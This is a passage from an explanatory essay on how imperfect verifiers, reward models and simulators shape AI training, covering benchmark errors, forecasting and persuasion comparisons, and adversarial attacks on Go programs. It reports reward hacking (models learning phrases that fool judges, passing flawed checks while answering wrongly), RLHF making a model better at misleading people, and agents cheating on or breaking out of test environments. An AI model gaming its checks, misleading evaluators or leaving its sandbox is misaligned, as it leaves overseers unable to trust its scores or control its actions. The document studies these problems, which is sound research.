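*Random noise* makes some verdicts wrong by chance. A test with a time limit might fail a correct function when the computer is busy and pass it an hour later. Nothing about the function makes the mistake more likely, so the mistakes average out over many attempts.

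A checker with a *fixed blind spot* makes the same mistake about the same kind of answer every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because its answer key has 1/3. The paper cites an analysis of one collection of maths problems, in which over 38% of the answers that such a checker rejected were correct. More attempts don't help, because the checker will reject 12/36 every time, but they may not do much harm either. The model might learn to write 1/3, just as training on odd-length lists might leave its handling of even-length lists roughly unchanged.

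An *exploitable error* is a blind spot that gives the learner an easier way to earn the reward. For example, a function could recognise the ten test lists and return memorised answers. Language models that act as judges can have a cruder weakness. Research that Cai, Wang and colleagues cite found that judges passed between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". A model that trains against such a judge can learn to use the phrase instead of learning the mathematics. Raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure is *gaming*, and researchers call it *reward hacking* when the learner does it.

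### What random errors cost

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 5% of its attempts, and the verifier passes 2% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. The share of attempts that pass is

$$0.05\times 0.90+0.95\times 0.02=0.045+0.019=0.064$$

Of that 6.4%, about 30% is wrong (0.019/0.064), even though the verifier gives the correct verdict on 97.6% of all attempts. The model gives so many wrong answers that the small fraction the verifier accepts makes up a large share of the passes. Verifier errors therefore do the most harm on problems the model rarely solves. If the model solved half its problems, only about 2% of the passes would be wrong, compared with about 96% if it solved one in a thousand.

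Training can still work despite these errors. A right answer passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time, so a right answer earns 0.88 more reward on average. In general the difference is $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, where $\rho_0$ is the false-pass rate and $\rho_1$ the false-fail rate. Right answers earn more on average as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. But the errors make improvements harder to detect. Suppose some habit raises the model's true success rate from 5% to 6%. Detecting that improvement with the same confidence would take about 60% more attempts with this verifier than with a perfect one. A developer with a fast verifier can easily run the extra attempts.

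A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues propose two ways. Their *backward correction* replaces each observed reward $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R=\frac{\tilde R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

In the example, a pass becomes +1.114 and a fail −0.023, so right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. The *forward correction* needs only the false-fail rate, $\rho_1$. It weights each pass by $\rho_1$, here +0.1, and each fail by $\rho_1-1$, here −0.9. The average weight is then zero for a right answer and −0.88 for a wrong one, so the model improves by moving away from wrong answers. To estimate that rate during training, the researchers had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

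On four models and six sets of maths problems, training with the forward correction and appeals scored on average 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher than training with the uncorrected rule-based checker. For the largest model, the average rose from 41.1% to 43.1%. In a harsher test, the false-fail rate depended on how the model formatted its answer. Uncorrected training lowered a small model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

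So the corrections tolerate some systematic error. But they treat the verifier's error rates as fixed, and a learner that has found an exploitable error can raise the false-pass rate by changing what it writes. This may have happened in one comparison, where all four models had lower averages after training with a language model as the direct judge than after training with the rule-based checker. Llama-3.2-3B fell to 8.7% from 12.6% before training. The averages don't show why, but one would expect this result if the model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts.

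### When the learner finds the error

Suppose 2% of a model's attempts use a trick that always passes, and its honest attempts pass about 5% of the time. In the previous section's terms, the trick has a task-advantage ratio of about 20. Few real improvements in reasoning would give such a strong signal. Training makes the trick more common, and the score can approach 100% while the true success rate approaches zero.

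Cheap feedback allows more attempts, which help a learner find real solutions but also make this problem worse. More attempts give training more time to follow the signal, and they also turn up rarer ways to cheat. At 8.64 million attempts a day, a model would find a one-in-a-million trick about nine times a day. Six robots making a combined 107 trials a day would need about 26 years to find it once.

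Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the score and the ability part company. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automatic checks.) They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of attempts that pass and $q$ is the share of those passes that are wrong, the true success rate is $p(1-q)$. It falls during training whenever

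$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 80% while the wrong share of passes rises from 10% to 60%. The score looks much better, but the true success rate has dropped from 45% to 32%.

The initial share of wrong answers among the passes also matters, because wrong answers influence each update in proportion to their share. In one of the paper's simulations, the score and the true success rate both improved when 10% of the initial passes were wrong. When 30% were wrong, the true success rate rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell from the start.

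Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell from the training logs alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. The verifier could give exactly the same verdicts in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. Training would run identically in both, so the logs would have the same distribution, and no program that reads only the logs could distinguish the two. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help. The theorem limits what a developer can guarantee without other information about correctness. A programmer who reads a function and sees ten memorised answers will know what has happened, but reading the function adds information that the verifier did not supply.

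They also gave a small language model a task with a deliberately flawed verifier. The model had to replace a string of digits according to some rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. The hint in each prompt was a wrong answer with the correct last two digits, so the verifier accepted copies of it. They first trained the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, it passed the verifier on 99.4% of test prompts but gave the right answer on 2.2%.

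Because the flaw and the hint were planted, this result shows how bad hacking can get but not how often it happens. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a broader comparison, again with deliberate flaws. It trained a model with 4 billion parameters against several weakened verifiers while an exact verifier also scored every attempt. In every replication, training with an over-lenient verifier led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. The model exploited a second lenient verifier, built differently, even more.

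### Picking winners by an imperfect score

Much of training amounts to selection: the policy tries many things and keeps what scores well. A simple model shows how much of the resulting gain is real. Let the score of an attempt be its true quality $A$ plus an error $E$ that averages zero, where the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an attempt with score $s$, which in this notation is

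$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 10 and the error has one of 5, the fraction is 100/125, or 80%. An attempt that scores 30 points above average is then 24 points better than average, on expectation. If the error also has a standard deviation of 10, the attempt is only 15 points better. In both cases the real gain is smaller than the apparent one, but a higher score always means higher expected quality.

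That reassuring result depends on the error being normally distributed. Suppose the quality of a million attempts is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Each attempt's score equals its quality, except that one attempt in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 points. The table shows what happens if a developer keeps only attempts that score above some minimum.

| Minimum score | Attempts above it without the bug | Attempts above it with the bug | Average true quality |
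|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999,900 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | about 22,750 | 100 | 23.6 |
| 40 | about 32 | 100 | 10 |
| 60 | practically none | 100 | 0 |

The bug hardly matters to a developer who keeps the top 2% or so of attempts, but one who keeps only the very best scores ends up with attempts that are no better than average. Above 100 points, higher scores would again indicate better attempts, because every remaining attempt would have the bug.

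A *heavy-tailed* error has no upper limit, and its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. A very high score therefore probably comes from one extreme error rather than exceptional quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the benefit of selecting for higher scores shrinks to zero as selection becomes stricter. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection raises expected quality without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

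The evidence on real reward models is mildly encouraging. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that one reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a language model, and found that they were roughly normally distributed. But their theorems about selection assume that error and quality are independent, which they say seems to be false in practice. A pass-or-fail reward cannot have a heavy tail, because it never exceeds 1, yet the model trained with one in the digit task still learned to give almost nothing but wrong answers. The error in that task depended on what the model wrote, which changed during training.

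### Measuring over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means pushing up a proxy score until results on the true objective get worse. Measuring it takes a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled the better of two answers. They trained smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of these proxies and tracked both scores. As the proxy score went up, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

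They did this with reinforcement learning and also with *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimised answers have drifted from those of the original model. For best-of-n it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold scores followed

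$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the peak gold score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

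Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Penalising drift from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy's error is independent and normally distributed, because such an error would slow the true gain but not reverse it.

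Gao and colleagues did not find a neat rule for how results depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\varphi M)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ the permitted drift, $M$ the number of comparisons and $\varphi$ the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Extra drift helps only until $K$ reaches the logarithm of the data. After that, the developer has to collect more comparisons, and these bring slow returns.

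The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$, which grows by only 40% over that range while the number of comparisons grows 500-fold. When they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fit was somewhat looser. For the smallest proxy, the data were consistent with both this rule and a plain logarithm, which also grows very slowly. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, so the results don't show whether a policy in training follows the same rule.

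Making either the judge or the policy more capable seems to help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports higher gold scores for both larger judges and larger policies across 16 combinations. The paper warns against treating this as a universal law, because it tested few combinations, repeated no runs, and used the same learned evaluator to choose the versions to compare and to grade them.

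These experiments revise the 2022 findings but don't overturn them. The peak is higher and comes later with a better judge, but not with more optimisation against the same judge.

### Errors in well-known benchmarks

Benchmarks have verifiers too, and recent audits have found many errors in them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects and scores solutions by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate could be much lower among the remaining tasks, which models failed less often.

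OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Familiar problems make scores overstate a model's ability, while flawed tests make them understate it. OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and it later audited the harder SWE-bench Pro in July 2026.

A program can check answers to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems, but Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An automatic check is instant, but if the answer key is wrong, it will mark correct answers wrong every time.

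The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how harshly it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so only the lowest estimate falls in the range it considers reliable. During other evaluations in 2026, some agents broke into computers outside their test environment.

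### Building better verifiers

People who believe feedback is enough can reply that all these defects can be fixed. Developers can add even-length lists to the tests, and Epoch did correct its problems. How fully developers can fix a verifier depends on what kind it is.

Formal proof checking is the strongest case for treating a higher score as greater ability. A checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules, so a confident tone or a familiar opening phrase cannot affect the result. Unless the checker has a bug, an accepted proof proves the formal statement. This is why AlphaProof could learn from its own proofs without being misled by invalid ones.

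The remaining risk is an error in the statement being proved. Suppose someone translating a problem into Lean accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could "prove" the theorem in a few lines, and rewarding it for proofs would encourage it to look for such errors. A mathematician can guard against this by reading the statement, which may be one line long even if the proof takes hundreds of pages. But this safeguard weakens when models also write the statements, and write too many for people to read.

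The usual remedy in programming is to hide the tests, because a function cannot return memorised answers to inputs that the model has never seen. *EdgeBench* scored its agents on hidden cases for this reason. But hidden tests can still be flawed, as some in SWE-bench Verified are. They also lose some of their value when they supply the training reward, because training then adapts the model to their results even if it never sees the tests themselves. Developers therefore need a separate set of tests that they never use in training.

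A scoring model can score a program without running it. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one to read an agent's whole attempt at a programming task and estimate the probability that the attempt succeeded. Unlike a test suite, this model can give one failed attempt a better score than another. Reinforcement learning with tests alone brought a programming agent to 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and adding the scoring model brought it to 54.8%. The three-point difference is only 15 tasks out of 500, and the benchmark has the flaws described above. But the combination also beat tests alone on four other benchmarks, by between 1.5 and 2.5 points, so the improvement is less likely to be luck.

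Shum and colleagues also found that a scorer can be good for selection but bad for training. Two early versions were almost equally useful for picking the best of several finished attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The one that caused the collapse was worse at ranking successes above failures across the full range of attempts, and its stated probabilities were about three times further from the actual success rates. These flaws matter in training because reinforcement learning uses every score, while selection depends only on the top of the ranking. On Terminal Bench, another benchmark, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated scorer reached 15.0%, compared with 30.0% for one trained with tests alone.

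The scoring model is also limited by its training data, which consisted of attempts that the researchers had labelled by running tests. It may compensate for some mistakes in those tests, but it has no independent information about problems that all the tests miss.

Some tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no tests to run. Developers can instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared training with a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. They checked the medical answers with HealthBench, an external benchmark not used in training. Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under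 the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. The better judge clearly helped, but the score might still have fallen with more training.

A developer can also combine a cheap verifier with occasional accurate checks. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers by looking up whether each was correct. The training program then calculated a change to the policy that would make the wrong answers it had found less likely. It removed any part of that change that would alter the pass rate and added the rest to the ordinary update. Because this correction did not affect the pass rate, any probability the wrong answers lost went to correct ones. Without audits, the model had finished training with a true success rate of 2.2%. In separate runs from the same starting model, it reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and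 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

That difference is striking, but the right answer was easy to look up in this task. If a system made 8.64 million attempts a day and half of them passed, auditing a quarter of the passes would require more than a million audits a day. If each took a person one minute, the developer would need about 2,250 people working eight-hour days. Auditing a much smaller share might be enough, but the experiment did not test shares below a quarter. The developer could automate the audits instead, but an automatic audit is another verifier with errors of its own.

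## What "superhuman" requires

Suppose developers had a perfect verifier, so that a higher score always meant greater ability. Whether that ability could pass the human level would still depend on what "superhuman" means. The word has at least four meanings, and a system can satisfy one without the others. For a model that writes functions, they would be:

- On average: over many typical tasks, the model writes correct functions more often than the best programmer does.
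- In the worst case: nobody can find a task where the model fails badly and a competent programmer would not.
- Across an occupation: the model is better at everything a programmer does, including working out what a client wants and looking after the code for years.
- At equal cost or time: the model does better than a programmer who has the same hour or the same budget.

A pocket calculator beats everyone at multiplication on average, in the worst case and at equal time, but it can't do an accountant's job.

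### The record where scoring is fast

According to DeepMind's 2018 paper on AlphaZero in *Science*, the program played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours and 140 million games of Go in 13 days. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, and won 155 and lost 6. In Go, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program.

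AlphaZero beat programs rather than people, but those programs were much stronger than the best people. This is convincing evidence about ordinary play, so AlphaZero is superhuman on average. Whether it is superhuman with equal resources depends on which resources one counts. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 40 years would play about 146,000, and AlphaZero practiced on nearly a thousand times as many. After only 146,000 games, it would probably still have been weak.

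In mathematics, the best score on FrontierMath's hardest problems (Tier 4) was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, on a smaller set that Epoch AI had corrected. Each problem has a known answer, so at least one person could presumably solve it. The model can probably solve more of the problems than any one mathematician could, which would make it superhuman on average, but the score doesn't come from a direct comparison with people.

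Unsolved problems are a better test of whether AI can surpass people, because a correct proof goes beyond what anyone has managed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that he now rates language models more highly partly because they have solved important open problems. But a few solved problems don't show how often a model fails on others, so they don't establish that its average or worst-case performance is good.

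Anthropic has a task in which a model must speed up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic reports that within a year, its models went from making the code about 3 times faster to about 52 times faster. That is impressive progress on a task where checking a result mostly means timing the code. But the speedup is measured against the code the model started from, so we can't tell from this figure alone how a skilled engineer would do in the same time.

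### How much room is left above people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games are a misleading guide to how far AI can surpass people. They think few real-world cognitive tasks are like chess, where AI far outperforms people. In many tasks, they argue, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

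The forecasting argument has a simple mathematical form. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has probability $p$ and someone forecasts $q$, the expected score is

$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term is the unavoidable error. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60% expects a score of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster expects 0.21. Being wrong by ten percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.01, so even a perfect AI could barely beat this forecaster.

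But $p$ depends on what the forecaster knows. If more research showed that the chance was 90%, the unavoidable error would fall from 0.21 to 0.09. People might be close to the lowest error possible with the articles they have time to read, but a program that reads far more could get a lower one.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has several times compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of its analyses up to May, found the professionals ahead every time. It questions earlier claims of parity because most came from tests on past events, whose outcomes may have leaked into the bots' searches or training. The gap has since almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26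 in the summer. The last difference could easily be due to chance, although four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

Other comparisons are similarly close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. Teams forecast better than individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

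ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price on some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters had done worse than that price and that none had reliably beaten it. If people and bots score equally on those questions, it may only be because both stay close to the market price. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place. That is good evidence that bots belong among the top forecasters, but winning one tournament takes some luck.

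So far, AI has caught up with people at forecasting but has not clearly passed them. People may be near the limit of how good forecasts can be, or AI may be on its way to much better forecasts and happen to be level with people in 2026. Several more seasons of scores near zero would favour the first explanation. AI is probably still behind at some kinds of forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI is worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

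At equal cost, AI forecasting is already superhuman. According to Astral Codex Ten, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The leading bots in one Metaculus tournament cost about $1.40 per question.

### Persuasion and the limits of typing speed

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for them, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders shifted opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

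| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no human persuader in these two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

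The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests the AI was superhuman for a given amount of conversation only because it could fit more words into it.

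The results on written persuasion count against the headroom objection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines beat people where speed matters, but think speed is irrelevant in most areas. It mattered a great deal in written persuasion, because human persuaders were limited by how fast they could write rather than by chance.

The study doesn't disprove the exact prediction, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion on policy. One test did involve money: people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7. But giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly goes against a person's interests, and the 2025 essay had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. A proper test would involve trying to persuade people to do something clearly bad for them, which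 researchers could hardly do ethically. The effect on policy opinions also faded from an average of 12.9 points to 1.9 about ten months after the conversations with the AI, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. This evidence does not support so strong a claim, but the broader idea that people are near the limit at persuasion now looks wrong for text conversations. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) still defended the framework in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They based it on how slowly organisations adopt technology and on society's ability to prepare for misuse, and neither argument requires people to be near the limit. Their essay's optimism about controlling AI does partly depend on people being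 near the limit, because they expected control to be easier if AI did not far surpass people who use AI themselves.

The persuasion study also shows that superhuman performance need not come from fast feedback on the task itself. The researchers told general-purpose models to persuade by providing information, but did not train them on thousands of scored attempts at changing someone's mind.

### What a judge cannot recognise

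Anyone can score a forecast or a donation, even without knowing how the forecaster or persuader succeeded. Scores on many other tasks depend on a judge's opinion of the work. Suppose a model writes eight legal briefs, one of them better than any lawyer could write, and the judge finds all eight equally good. Every brief gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from its best one, even if the task has plenty of headroom.

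Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Training a model on such ratings would do little to make it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback made their model better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check its answers, but no better at answering correctly.

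A judge doesn't have to be right every time, because random mistakes average out. Even if a judge picks the better of two answers only 55% of the time, about a thousand comparisons are enough to show which is better.

A model can also outperform the source of its training labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, presumably because it already had the ability from pretraining and the labels only had to bring it out. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what a judge of legal briefs would need. Judges can probably train a system to surpass them even if they are only slightly better than chance, but they must be able to see some difference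 in quality.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Even in Go, where every win can be verified, a program can play far better than people on average and still play terribly in the worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo, like AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself. The attacking program instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could give KataGo's network any position and see which move it favoured, but could not look inside the network. Because an untrained attacker would never beat KataGo at full strength, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

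The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second attacker learned to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then capture it. KataGo did not detect the threat in time. The attacker won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

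The attacker beat KataGo but was bad at Go in general and lost even to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The reasoning for calling AlphaZero superhuman relies on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. That assumption works well for ordinary play but fails against an opponent that specialises in exploiting one weakness. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

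The contest was somewhat unfair, because the attacker could practise endlessly against a version of KataGo that never learned from its losses. A human champion would probably notice the trick after a game or two. But novices can learn to avoid it, so KataGo made a mistake that a competent person would not make.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the known attacks to its training. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. Both defences worked against old attacks, but new attackers found ways through:

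| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, to December 2023 | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | A ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more attacks, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
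| The same | A long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The last attacker used less than 5% of the defender's computing power. For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. The researchers therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely see dangerous rings, and what it learns about one kind of ring seems to help little with other kinds.

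Even with Go's nearly ideal feedback, a program learns only about the positions its games reach. The defences did help, since attackers generally won less often when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible with significant design changes.

### Reliability and whole jobs

Most tasks have no opponent searching for weaknesses, but long tasks can expose them anyway. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

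$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

To finish a 100-step task 99% of the time, a system would need to get about 99.99% of steps right. A system that gets 99% of steps right but repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm would finish about 90% of the time. Higher average accuracy may not make a system this reliable. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI* describes a study by Rabanser and colleagues (2026), which found that newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones but barely more consistent from run to run.

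People are reliable by comparison. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions. This overstates human reliability relative to machines, because most human mistakes kill nobody. Other drivers brake, and seat belts and crash barriers save lives. Still, a driverless car has to match that fatality rate on the same roads. A later section compares the crash rates.

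Practising at that level is also hard. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which improved through self-play in a few hours, with driverless cars, which spent over two decades in a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving. Developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

Being superhuman at an occupation requires more than being superhuman at its main task. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who also inspect and repair their vehicles, keep food at the right temperature, deal with customers and sometimes unload the freight. A system that was superhuman at motorway driving, even in the worst case, would be far from a superhuman truck driver. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with canvassers only in text conversations, so their result doesn't extend to door-to-door canvassing.

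At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). The fastest robot a year earlier had taken more than 20 seconds. But another newsletter, Understanding Robots, noted that robots in the event stopped by running into a barrier, and that one caught fire. Only the time to the finish line counted, so being unable to stop did not affect a robot's result.

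The record is also weak evidence about learning, because motors can be stronger than muscles, and cars have been faster than people for over a century. Handling objects depends less on power. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, although its maker claimed newer versions were twice as fast.

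## From the simulator to the world

A robot that takes 40 seconds to move a box can make at most 2,160 attempts a day. Developers who want more attempts usually use a *simulator*, a program that calculates how a robot and its surroundings would move. Thousands of copies can run at once, each faster than real time, and a simulated robot that falls over needs no repair. The simulator is then part of the verifier, because the policy is rewarded for what happens in the simulator, so the reward has fidelity only to the extent that the simulator matches the world. The difference between a policy's performance in a simulator and its performance in the world is the *sim-to-real gap*.

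### How small errors add up

Suppose that at every step the simulator differs from reality by at most $\varepsilon$ in *total variation*. This means that for any event that might happen next, such as a cup slipping from a gripper, its probability in the simulator and its probability in the world differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Over an attempt of $H$ steps, a policy's success rates then satisfy

$$|P_{\text{sim}}(\text{success})-P_{\text{real}}(\text{success})|\le H\varepsilon$$

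To see why, suppose the policy makes one attempt in the simulator and one in the world, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible. At each step, the attempts diverge with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the probability that they diverge within $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. If they never diverge, they end the same way.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 50 steps, the bound is 5 percentage points, so a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator succeeds at least 85% of the time in the world. With 1,000 steps, the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A slightly sharper bound, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$, gives 63 points, which guarantees the same policy a success rate of only about 27%. A robot that receives 50 commands a second reaches 1,000 steps in 20 seconds, and folding a shirt can easily take longer.

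This is a worst case, because a policy that observes the results of its actions can often correct small errors before they build up. Total variation also overstates harmless errors. If a simulated foot lands very slightly away from where the real one would, $\varepsilon$ can be close to 1 even though the robot walks just as well. The calculation is most useful for occasional errors that matter, such as a grip that fails once in a thousand steps in the world and never in the simulator.

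### Why training makes the gap worse

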